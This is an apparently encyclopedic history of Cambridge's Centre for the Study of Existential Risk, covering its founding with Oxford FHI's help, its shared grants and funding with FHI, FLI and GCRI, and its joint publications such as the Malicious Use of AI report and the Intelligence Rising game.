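# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and its relations with FHI, FLI and other risk institutes

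## The institutes and how CSER was set up with Oxford's help

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies threats that could end or cripple human civilisation, including engineered diseases, artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war and extreme climate change. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who co-founded Skype, launched it in November 2012. Oxford already had an institute with similar concerns, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and CSER's first manager was an FHI employee. Two American organisations of roughly the same age, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), work on much the same dangers.

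### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so it can include disasters with survivors. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's first executive director, gave almost the same definition to the journalist Richard Sergay, and his examples included a nuclear war whose survivors struggle to rebuild civilisation. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, such as the death of a significant fraction of humanity, whether or not the harm is permanent. A plague that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the world recovered within a century.

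In practice people in the field use both terms loosely, so a difference in names doesn't reliably indicate a difference in subject. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times, confined existential risks to those that are "our fault", meaning those from human technology. He left out asteroids and volcanoes because scientists had already studied them fairly well and he thought them the smaller danger. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us* page now gives the aim as reducing the risk of extinction or civilisational collapse, and doesn't mention lost potential. GCRI's name refers to the wider category, but its director, Baum (2015), told readers of an online forum that he and his colleagues concentrate on catastrophes that could do major permanent harm, which he called similar to some uses of "existential risk".

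### The four institutes

FHI was the oldest of the four. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 as a multidisciplinary research group under Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, at first for three years, with money from the donor James Martin. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of its long-serving researchers, records only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in the early years and about 40 staff at the peak, just before the Covid pandemic. The institute's researchers worked on existential risk, the ethics of human enhancement and, increasingly from about 2010, the safety and governance of AI. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

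CSER is also part of its university, and since 2023 it has belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. It reports a full-time team of fourteen, who work on biological risks, environmental risks, AI and how to manage extreme technological risk in general. Its current director, Sonja Amadae, is a political scientist who writes on nuclear war. She arrived in March 2025, according to her University of Cambridge page.

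FLI is a charity, and research is only part of its work. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry lists five founders in 2014: Tallinn, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tallinn still sits on the board. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* profile lists it as a tax-exempt non-profit in Campbell, California. Volunteers ran it at first. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* page now puts the full-time staff at more than 20, most of them in policy, outreach and grantmaking.

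The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a think tank founded in 2011 by Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, who had met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for people who study risk. GCRI still says its job is to bridge scholarship and practical decisions in government and industry. It has no central office. Idealist's listing, *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (A Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs Project)*, places it under another non-profit, in Calabasas, California. In GCRI's annual report for 2024, Baum wrote that it was ending the year with its "smallest team ever".

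Of the four institutes, FHI and CSER had the most in common. Both were part of old English universities, and both sought much of their money from academic grant committees. This shared search for grants first brought them together.

### A taxi in Copenhagen and a proposed centre

In the summer of 2011 Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn and asked him what he was working on. Tallinn replied, partly, that he spent a lot of his time trying to improve humanity's odds. He thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from cancer or heart disease, though Price added in his essay that Tallinn was not always that pessimistic. Price knew the argument about dangerous AI but had never met anyone from the software business who took it so seriously.

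Price was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. He already knew Rees, who was then master of Trinity College there and a former president of the Royal Society. Rees had published a book on catastrophic risk, *Our Final Century*, in 2003 and worried mostly about biotechnology. Price thought he might be useful as "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles. He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, and the three agreed to try to set up a centre.

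The centre was announced on Sunday 25 November 2012. Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, called it "proposed", and the University of Cambridge wrote in its own article that three people had "come together to propose" it. The news may have come out earlier. A user of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, recalled that it had appeared there in April, but a single forum comment is weak evidence.

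Price was open about wanting Cambridge's name on the project to lend its ideas respectability. He granted that some of them sounded like science fiction, but argued that it would itself be a danger if this kept them outside "serious" investigation. In November 2012 he and the other two had the university's name, a growing list of eminent advisers and a good deal of press attention, but no premises or long-term funding. All three also had other demanding jobs.

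### The approach to FHI and the failed bids

Soon after the announcement, Price contacted FHI to suggest applying for academic grants together. The grants were meant to fund CSER's first research programmes and joint work by researchers at the two institutes. His contact was Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had a doctorate in genomics and managed FHI's research programmes. By January 2013 they had submitted a first application to the European Research Council, the European Union's main funder of basic research.

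The applicants called their proposed five-year programme "A New Science of Existential Risk". Its four investigators were Price, Rees and the economist Partha Dasgupta from Cambridge, and Bostrom from Oxford. The proposal passed the first and second rounds, and the applicants waited for a final decision at the end of 2013. They expected to hire a full research team the following spring if they won. The bid failed, but it brought CSER a senior ally in Dasgupta, an authority on sustainability and on what one generation owes the next, who joined through the application.

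The council turned the proposal down. Ó hÉigeartaigh told a reader in the comments on *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* that reviewers had ranked it very highly, but that it had always been a long shot because the team had asked for a lot of money for something that was not a "traditional" academic discipline. An application that autumn to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council was also ranked well but not funded.

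He was a disappointed applicant, and the reviewers' comments might have given different reasons. But his explanation fits what Sandberg wrote about FHI's beginnings, when funders preferred research with a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI had neither. If both men are right, applying together could not solve the problem, even with distinguished names on the application, because both institutes worked in an unrecognised field.

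### One manager for two institutes

While the European bid was still pending, the founders gave CSER the means to hold events and employ people. About nine months after the launch, Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities would host CSER and handle its logistics. He would be acting manager for the next six to twelve months under the three founders. A seed gift from Tallinn would pay for lectures, workshops, public outreach and further grant applications. It would also pay FHI for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, and FHI would use the money for part-time staff to take over some of his duties.

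Ó hÉigeartaigh signed that update with both job titles, academic manager at Oxford and acting academic manager at Cambridge. The only rivalry in the exchange that followed was joking. One reader welcomed the competition between "the greatest university in the world and another university", and Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that, working for both, he no longer knew whom he could safely support at water polo and tiddlywinks.

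One reader asked more pointedly why the founders did not pay for the centre themselves or do the work as volunteers. Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that Price and Rees were not rich enough to fund a research centre, and that Tallinn was already giving to CSER, FHI and other organisations. He also thought that a centre with grants from respected academic bodies would probably look more reputable than one funded by its own organisers. As for volunteering, he said the founders were already meeting funders, recruiting advisers and talking to the press, and he saw little sense in having Rees answer the general email account.

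### The two institutes' finances in April 2014

The best figures for this period come from *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014). Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at FHI, wanted to know how much more money each institute could use. He warned readers that he was probably biased towards asking FHI and CSER easy questions, and Ó hÉigeartaigh managed both institutes. These ties are more of a concern for the list of FHI's achievements that opens the notes than for the budgets and headcounts.

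FHI was much larger than CSER, but its funding was not secure. Its budget for the past year had been about £700,000, which directly paid for 12 staff: nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator. It held about £100,000 in reserves and unrestricted funds. More than four fifths of its funding came from industry and academic funders through two large projects, which would end in August 2015 and April 2016. It had no guaranteed grant income after that.

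CSER had received £60,000 from Tallinn and had spent some of it. A further £24,000 allowed Ó hÉigeartaigh to move to Cambridge and work there four days a week. Someone had also promised £50,000 a year, probably for three years, but CSER needed £20,000 a year more to fund one postdoctoral researcher. A researcher at FHI cost about £55,000 a year with bare essentials and £77,000 with travel, events and a share of the administration, so Tallinn's gift would have paid for roughly one researcher for one year.

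Ó hÉigeartaigh was then increasing his time at CSER from 30% to 80%, with the remaining 20% at FHI. This was a loss for Oxford. In the same conversation he described FHI as short of people to do his kind of work, and one of his main tasks there was to keep management work away from Bostrom so that Bostrom could do research. FHI had recently found two very good project management candidates and could afford only one of them.

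He said that with £1.5 million to £2 million, CSER could hire a full-time director, four postdocs and half an administrator for three years. An application to a major foundation for £1.5 million was due to go in that May. With about £5 million, CSER could carry out the plan in the large grant application that had recently failed, with a director, eight or nine postdocs, a project manager and an administrator. Asked what FHI would do with around £3 million, Ó hÉigeartaigh still put a shared research programme first, whether with CSER (along the lines of the rejected proposal), FLI or both.

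CSER took more than another year to become a working research group. Its official founding date, November 2012, is the date of a press announcement. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* case study, submitted to the 2021 national assessment of university research, dates Ó hÉigeartaigh's employment there only from April 2015. The first postdocs started that September, after CSER had won its own grants, and *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) records growth from one researcher to eight over the following year.

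### What FHI wanted from a second centre

FHI was a small institute with uncertain funding, but it gave most of its manager's time to setting up CSER. In 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI regarded the founding of CSER as a matter of the highest priority, and he gave three reasons. He expected the research itself to be valuable, and he thought that a high-profile centre in Cambridge would raise the reputation of the whole field. He also thought that "academic heavy-hitters" like Rees and Price could reach policymakers and the public.

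The first of these is about research and the rest are about the subject's standing, which Bostrom's group could not build alone. As long as only one institute studied existential risk, outsiders could dismiss the subject as that institute's hobby. The reasoning also matches Sandberg's description of FHI's general approach, which was to pick up a neglected topic, show that progress was possible and then, with luck, hand it on to others. By April 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh was already listing the "two similar high-profile centres at Cambridge and MIT" among FHI's achievements, because FHI people had advised and supported both.

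That probably overstates Oxford's role in the Cambridge case a little. Price, Rees and Tallinn had the idea, announced it and found the first money, and Price approached FHI only afterwards. FHI supplied Bostrom as a co-applicant and, more importantly, Ó hÉigeartaigh. Cambridge's accounts leave this out. CSER's page on its own history does not mention FHI, and the 2021 case study mentions it only as a partner on a later report about the misuse of AI. The evidence for Oxford's help therefore comes almost entirely from three people who worked at FHI. Two of them wrote at the time and gave dates, sums and percentages, and nothing in Cambridge's accounts contradicts them.

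The third is Sandberg, who warned that his history would be neither unbiased nor complete. He credits Ó hÉigeartaigh, "the only person known to be able to work on the Oxford-Cambridge bus", with a crucial part in establishing CSER and calls him its founding executive director. He describes the two centres as "in many ways sibling institutes" that had the same core subject but followed separate paths, and thinks each gained from the other's different approach. "Sibling" seems fair, because CSER was never a branch of FHI but could hardly have run for its first two years without FHI's manager.

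## Shared grants, joint centres and competition for money

CSER and FHI applied together to research councils in 2013 but were turned down. In 2015 they won a joint grant from private donors through FLI.

### The 2015 grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to its *Our history* page, AI developers from universities and companies met experts in economics, law and ethics there and identified promising research directions. That month Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, put up $10 million for research grants on making AI safe. Open Philanthropy added to this money. It is a large American grant-maker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

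FLI's grant competition drew nearly 300 applicants and awarded nearly $7 million, according to *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), published by the Oxford Martin School, FHI's parent body at Oxford. The largest award, $1.5 million (about £1 million), went to FHI and CSER for a joint AI policy centre, the Strategic AI Research Centre. FHI researchers also won two grants of their own.

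### The Strategic AI Research Centre

The applicants promised to work out policies that governments and companies could adopt as AI came to exceed human ability in most fields. In the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* summary, they argued that policy on nuclear fission had followed the technology, and that catastrophic risks had resulted. Safety strategies for superhuman AI might take decades to put in place, so they wanted to draft and test them before anyone could build such a system.

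No public breakdown shows how the two universities divided the $1.5 million, but most of the visible work happened in Oxford. Bostrom was both the named recipient and the centre's director. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) lists three papers from the centre, all by FHI people. Bostrom wrote about the consequences of AI developers publishing their work openly, Toby Ord drafted a study of the atomic bomb project and its lessons for AI, and Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors wrote about AI agents that people can safely interrupt. The centre also held two workshops, both in Oxford. Kumar lists eight continuing projects as well, and the only one credited to Cambridge was setting up another centre.

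The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced that it and FHI would receive the money together, while Bostrom said that it would "enable Oxford to expand its research in this area". Sandberg later said that FHI had won $1.8 million in the round, a figure that probably includes the whole joint award rather than just FHI's share.

This doesn't show that Oxford took more than its share, because CSER had almost nobody to spend the money on. In April 2015, *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) still described it as a network of people with no physical home. CSER planned to hire a postdoc for AI policy in the spring of 2016. Cambridge's share may have funded that post, but the announcement didn't name a funder.

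The joint centre's most lasting product was the Governance of AI Program at Oxford. In 2016 Carrick Flynn was helping Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, to set up a research group on the global politics of AI. Dafoe moved to FHI in 2017 and started the program there. According to a later update to Kumar's article, it was the main research programme to grow out of the joint centre. It became FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it left Oxford and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Cambridge had no obvious part in this, although CSER's staff page lists Dafoe as a research affiliate.

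### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

Five months after the FLI award, Cambridge won a much larger grant of its own from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. It provided £10 million (about $15 million) over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). The proposal came from CSER, but CFI was to be a separate centre. Price became its director and Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, his deputy. CFI also had branches at Oxford under Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan and at Berkeley under Stuart Russell.

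CFI covered more than CSER's work on AI, which concentrated on catastrophe and superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, gave autonomous weapons as an example of the nearer-term problems CFI would take on. He expected about ten new postdoctoral posts across the four universities and other places. He thought ten years of funding would let talented people plan a career in the field, which short grants had made difficult.

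The wider subject may have helped win the money. Existential risk belonged to no traditional discipline, but a centre on the future of intelligence could recruit computer scientists and philosophers for work their own departments would recognise. The trust had also asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", so an unusual subject was less of a handicap this time.

Cambridge led CFI and Oxford was a partner, the reverse of how the Strategic AI Research Centre had worked in practice. Bostrom seems not to have minded. In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), he said he was "thrilled" and expected the money to help FHI expand its own research. The two centres were also meant to work together, and FHI staff expected CFI to extend the joint centre's work over the next decade.

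### Founders, advisers and donors in common

Many of the same people founded, advised and paid for these organisations. Tallinn, who co-founded both CSER and FLI, is the closest link. He spoke at FLI's launch in May 2014 on a panel with George Church, a biotechnology expert who advised CSER. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) was friendly towards FLI and predicted that it could become an important voice.

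The University of Cambridge (2014) named Max Tegmark, another FLI founder, as a member of CSER's advisory board that same month, along with Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell. CSER also welcomed Musk to the board in an undated notice. FLI's largest award in 2015 therefore went partly to a centre that one FLI founder had helped to create and another advised. Musk, the main donor, was also an adviser to the centre, either then or later.

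These ties may have helped the application, but the programme put its applicants through academic review, and the joint bid was strong apart from the ties. Its leader, Bostrom, had published a bestselling book on superintelligence the year before.

The advisory board later changed. A Centre for the Study of Existential Risk list from the tenure of Matthew Connelly, who became director in 2023, still includes Tallinn and Rees but not Tegmark, Musk or Russell. It also includes GCRI's director, Baum, but not Bostrom. Tallinn is the only CSER founder among the five directors on the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Baron Martin Rees* profile, a secondary source, also places Rees on FLI's scientific advisory board.

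### Later money from FLI and Tallinn

FLI later granted CSER $1 million, according to its *University of Cambridge* (2023) grant page, which also credits FLI's support over the previous year with funding a five-year post for a director. Connelly took up the post in July 2023. According to the page, CSER could not have recruited a director of his calibre without FLI. Grant summaries tend to overstate the donor's role, but $1 million was a large sum for a centre of CSER's size. Connelly left before the five years were up, and Amadae is now director.

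Tallinn has given much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to organisations on behalf of him and a few other donors. Its published list runs from 2019 to 2026. Adding up the entries for each of the four institutes gives these totals:

| Institute | Total recommended | Years with grants |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | $1,013,000 | 2020–2021 |
| FLI | $640,000 | 2019–2020 |
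| GCRI | $555,000 | 2019–2024 |
| CSER | $292,000 | 2019–2021 |

The totals for FHI and CSER include money for their collaborations with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups. FHI's total also includes $270,000 for its AI governance team. Although Tallinn co-founded CSER, it has the smallest total in the table, below even that of the much smaller GCRI. The table covers only one channel, however, and he may have given CSER more directly, as he did with his seed gift.

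CSER last received a grant by name in 2021, for $145,000. In the same round the fund recommended $1 million for the Cambridge research group of David Krueger, an AI safety researcher whom CSER lists as an affiliate. In 2024 it recommended $280,000 for AI: Futures and Responsibility, the Cambridge programme that Ó hÉigeartaigh now directs. Tallinn was therefore still supporting work at Cambridge, but through AI projects rather than CSER itself. FLI also gave money through the fund in 2023 and 2024, none of which went to CSER. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, joined Tallinn as a donor in the 2026 round, but CSER isn't among the recipients.

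### Open Philanthropy's grants to Oxford and Cambridge

Open Philanthropy gave FHI far more than Tallinn's fund gave any of the four. It became FHI's most important funder, awarding £1.6 million in 2017 and much more the following year. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* page gives the 2018 figure as up to £13,428,434 over three years, part of it conditional on successful hiring. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) put the upfront commitment at £6 million and called the donation the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The money was to pay for research on AI and biosecurity, a training programme for young researchers and scholarships for up to eight graduate students.

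FHI never spent a large part of the grant. Sandberg blamed the faculty, which had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring. FHI therefore gained less than the headline sum suggests, though even the upfront £6 million was more than eight times its 2014 budget.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have made a comparable grant to CSER, or any direct grant, though a small one could have been missed. CSER shared in the 2015 award that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. Open Philanthropy also paid for student programmes on existential risk in Cambridge, but these were separate from CSER. The Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge in America* page copies a record of another grant, $517,693 for a test of how well AI agents handle data science. One of the project's three leaders, José Hernández-Orallo, is a CSER affiliate, but that does not make it a grant to CSER.

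CSER received little other effective altruist money. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) report lists $6,917 for a research assistant to two CSER researchers, Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin. The same round offered up to $200,000 for Krueger's laboratory.

It is unclear why Open Philanthropy favoured Oxford so heavily. Beckstead, who investigated the 2018 award for Open Philanthropy, was a former FHI fellow. But he had also written up both institutes' finances in 2014 and knew in some detail what CSER could do with more money, so he hadn't simply overlooked it. CSER may never have asked for a large grant, so the difference in funding doesn't necessarily mean that it lost a competition with FHI.

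### How much rivalry was there?

The institutes competed for money because they often applied to the same donors, and a grant to one left less for the others. In the first half of 2021, Tallinn's fund considered CSER, GCRI and projects with FHI in the same round.

As early as 2013, in the forum discussion where readers joked about Oxford and Cambridge, one reader complained of seeing "more fighting for funds than actual x-risks resistance". He meant the field in general, and his worst example was the Lifeboat Foundation, not CSER or FHI. The update he was answering gave an example of cooperation. In it, Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that Luke Muehlhauser, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group, had offered to direct some of its volunteers to CSER.

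The institutes also wanted similar staff. In late 2015 FHI was looking for AI safety researchers while CSER was preparing to hire in AI policy. Yet when Ó hÉigeartaigh announced CFI, he advertised openings at FHI and MIRI alongside CSER's own, which suggests the institutes were not fighting over recruits. The same announcements included routine university self-promotion. Price praised Cambridge's "enviable record of leadership" and named Charles Babbage and Alan Turing, while the Oxford Martin School called FHI the largest institute in the world working on superhuman AI.

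The institutes report no serious dispute over staff or grants in their published accounts. The idea of a feud between CSER and FHI seems to come from the old rivalry between their universities, and the jokes of 2013 are the nearest thing to evidence for it. People don't usually air grievances in press releases, grant pages or a farewell history, so private quarrels may have gone unrecorded. If there were any, they didn't stop Bostrom and the Cambridge group from working together on two successful grants in 2015.

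## Joint publications and student training in Cambridge

Researchers at CSER and FHI continued to write together after the 2015 grants, and one of FHI's longest-serving members was still writing with CSER researchers after FHI closed. Most of this work concerned AI or advice to the British government. CSER did much less with GCRI. A well-funded summer programme for young researchers also developed in Cambridge, with little visible help from CSER.

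### A report and a game about AI

The best-known joint publication, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), came out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017 on how "bad actors" might use AI. Sandberg credits FHI alone with organising the workshop, but according to the report, FHI, CSER and CFI organised it jointly, and Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER co-chaired it. Two of FLI's founders, Tallinn and Krakovna, also took part.

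On the first day, specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave talks, and groups then worked through possible attacks and defences. Some participants met again the next day, agreed that the subject needed a research agenda and voted on which defences looked useful and practical. Brundage, Avin and their co-authors then wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended.

The report has 26 authors, listed in order of contribution. Seven listed FHI as an affiliation and four listed CSER. The rest came from OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, several universities and elsewhere. Brundage is first and Avin, of CSER, is second, but CSER's other three authors, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, are sixteenth to eighteenth. CSER therefore supplied one of the two lead authors and probably did less of the remaining work than FHI.

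Brundage and colleagues wrote about deliberate harm using technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They left out accidents, mass unemployment and races between AI developers. They expected AI to change the threat in three ways. It would make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more targets. It would allow attacks that no human could manage unaided, including ones that exploit weaknesses in the defenders' own AI systems. And it would make attacks more precise and harder to trace.

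Their example of the first change was spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a message tailored to one victim. A human fraudster has to choose between sending a few careful messages and sending many crude ones. Software that can research victims and write to them makes it possible to send many careful ones. They applied the same reasoning to physical attacks, such as drone attacks, and to politics, where they worried about surveillance and targeted propaganda.

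*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that AI researchers let the danger of misuse influence what they worked on. It also asked the field to consider assessing some research for risk before publishing it, as computer security researchers already did. This request was awkward because AI researchers were used to publishing openly, and the report presented it as a question to explore rather than a settled policy. The report left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run. Some participants in the workshop behind the report thought the biggest threat was the concentration of power in the organisations that provide AI, which the report treated as outside its scope.

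Avin also led work on a strategy game, Intelligence Rising, in which players act out a race to build very powerful AI. It began in 2018 as an unstructured role-play. In the late summer of 2019, Avin led a five-day session at FHI that produced the first complete set of rules. The project's first paper, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, followed in December 2019 and recommended the method for identifying critical decisions and research gaps, and for teaching people about AI policy. FHI hosted a second session in February 2020, and an online version was in testing by April.

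The teams represent governments, usually those of the United States and China, and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. An independent specialist questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

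The facilitators recalled that players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and that the side losing the race often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. In the games, companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in private. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. The facilitators also became more accepting of a Chinese "win", especially where an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

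These are recollections by people who ran the game, and Avin and Ross Gruetzemacher had also helped to develop it. Its rules assume something like a race, so the games can't show how likely a real race is. How players behaved once a race had started is more informative, though they knew that nobody would die if they chose war.

Cambridge contributed more to the game than Oxford did. FHI hosted both design sessions, but Avin worked at CSER, and Gruetzemacher, whose main post was at Wichita State University, lists CSER among his affiliations. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay took over the game in 2024.

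### Policy papers and a study of systemic risk

CSER and FHI also advised the British government jointly with a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer et al., 2021) set out what Britain should do about extreme risks after Covid. Its eleven authors included Toby Ord, Cassidy Nelson and Gregory Lewis from FHI, Haydn Belfield from CSER, and Angus Mercer, who ran the think tank. CSER describes the think tank's authors as its own research affiliates, so the two organisations were not clearly separate.

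Ord and colleagues compared 2021 with 1945, when Britain came out of a war with the chance to remake itself and went on to rebuild its economy and found the National Health Service. Covid had killed tens of thousands of people in Britain and cost more than £300 billion, and they argued that ministers should act while people still remembered this. The next disaster might not be a pandemic, and their recommendations covered biosecurity, AI, research funding and the management of risk across government, for action within twelve months. They thought that tens of millions of pounds would achieve a great deal. That is very little compared with the cost of Covid, although the comparison doesn't show how much danger each measure would remove.

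Sandberg records that the Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned the report favourably in a speech. In February 2022 a shorter paper, *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer 2022), applied similar ideas to the government's resilience plans. Among other things, it proposed a light set of arrangements through which United Nations members could deal with extreme risks, starting with countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand and perhaps leading to a treaty.

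Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer signed with their job titles, Ó hÉigeartaigh as CSER's executive director and Ord as a senior research fellow at FHI. The paper is therefore better evidence of cooperation between the institutes than a journal article with authors from both. Academics often write with colleagues elsewhere without involving their employers, but here the head of CSER signed a common position on government policy.

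FHI's closure ended that kind of cooperation but not all the personal ties behind it. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) was submitted to its journal in June 2024, about ten weeks after FHI closed. Sandberg is one of its twelve authors, and was at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm by the time it appeared in print. Nine of the others worked at CSER, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was at CFI. One of the nine, Luke Kemp, had earlier written *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique of the field, with an FHI researcher.

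The 2025 paper combines research on the worst things that could happen to humanity, such as nuclear war or an engineered plague, with research on how trouble spreads through a closely connected world, which usually considers smaller disasters. The two fields had little contact. The paper defines "the global system" as the worldwide network of economic, political, social and cultural relations, and argues that almost every global catastrophe would depend on how this system reacted.

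The paper starts from the difference between a hazard, such as an asteroid, and vulnerability, which is how badly a society copes when the hazard arrives. Early work in the field often equated risk with the hazard. But the damage also depends on feedbacks, in which a change has effects that reinforce it or damp it down. If one country bans food exports after a bad harvest, for example, prices rise and other countries have more reason to do the same. The paper's main claim is that much global catastrophic risk comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that the global system itself produces. It allows a few exceptions, such as an exotic physical event that would destroy the Earth whatever people did.

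The paper offers a framework for thinking about causes, which it says is not a complete causal model. It doesn't estimate how much of the total risk is systemic. FHI, Sandberg's old institute, had already worked with the reinsurer Amlin on systemic risk in insurance, and they produced a scoring system for it in 2015.

### CSER and GCRI

CSER and GCRI have done little together, and their main link is Baum. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists him as a CSER research affiliate since 2017 and a member of its advisory board since 2023. He gave a seminar at CSER in June 2017, spoke at a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk in April 2018 and gave CSER an online talk about GCRI's recent work in September 2020.

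There is much less joint writing. On its page about Baum, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) includes one report with his name on it, *Resetting the frame*. Catherine Rhodes of CSER is its first author and Baum the second of ten. He leaves it out of the reports in his CV, which suggests it was not a major project for him. None of his co-authors on journal articles appears to have been on CSER's staff at the time. The nearest case is a 2019 paper on the long-term future of civilisation by Baum and thirteen others. One co-author, Matthijs Maas, later worked at CSER, and two others, Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, were at FHI when they contributed.

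CSER and GCRI researchers have also disagreed in print. SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed methods for estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe, and criticised the field for often relying on weak ones. Seth Baum of GCRI replied in the journal *Futures* in 2020, arguing, according to his website's summary, that the best methods are also the hardest to put into practice. Beard, Rowe and Fox then published a response. The exchange did no obvious harm to relations, since Baum joined CSER's advisory board three years later.

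The two institutes are not known to have made a joint submission to a government. When a House of Lords committee asked for evidence on extreme risks, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues submitted *Written evidence (RSK0063)* on behalf of CSER alone. Maas was among them, but by then he was representing Cambridge.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) says in *Collaborative Publishing with GCRI* that it publishes "extensively with outside scholars" at every stage of their careers. Baum wrote three journal articles in 2015 and 2016 with David Denkenberger, a founder of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He also took part in three FHI events in 2014, before CSER had a research team. GCRI may have found its partners before CSER was ready to collaborate.

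### Why publication data can't settle the matter

Nobody seems to have counted the joint papers, though a count would be better evidence than a few prominent examples. The closest thing is a survey of the whole field. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic publications, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437 documents. The yearly number grew from about ten in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

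They then used software to cluster documents whose reference lists overlapped. They read the results and removed clusters on unrelated subjects, such as those that used "existential risk" in connection with a patient's illness. This left 1,105 documents and ten clusters for the review. The clusters covered the field's basic texts, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk and new biotechnology, but none was devoted to nuclear war.

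Baum and Denkenberger had published the most documents. Many of the most prolific authors worked at ALLFED, GCRI, CSER or FHI. Jehn and colleagues expected this, since these organisations are the most openly devoted to the subject, but warned that prolific authors are not necessarily influential. Oxford was well ahead of Cambridge by citations and the catalogue's own relevance score. The leading works on these measures were Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he edited with Milan Ćirković, and Ord's *The Precipice*.

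None of this shows how often the institutes published together. OpenAlex mainly records authors' universities, not the institutes within them, so it counts a CSER paper as Cambridge's, along with papers from any other Cambridge department that use the search terms. An article by one person at FHI and one at CSER would appear as joint work between Oxford and Cambridge, as would an article by an Oxford researcher and a Cambridge researcher who had never worked at either institute.

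The clusters don't help to count joint papers either, because they group researchers by the works they cite. Two researchers who had never met, or who disagreed about most things, could end up in the same cluster by citing the same books. A proper count would require matching each author with an employer in the year of publication.

Five of the review's nine authors also worked at organisations they named as leading, three at CSER and two at ALLFED. The team used its own judgement to decide which clusters belonged to the field, so the boundaries it drew should be treated with some care. The ranking of authors needs less caution because anyone can check it using the published data and code.

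### The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative

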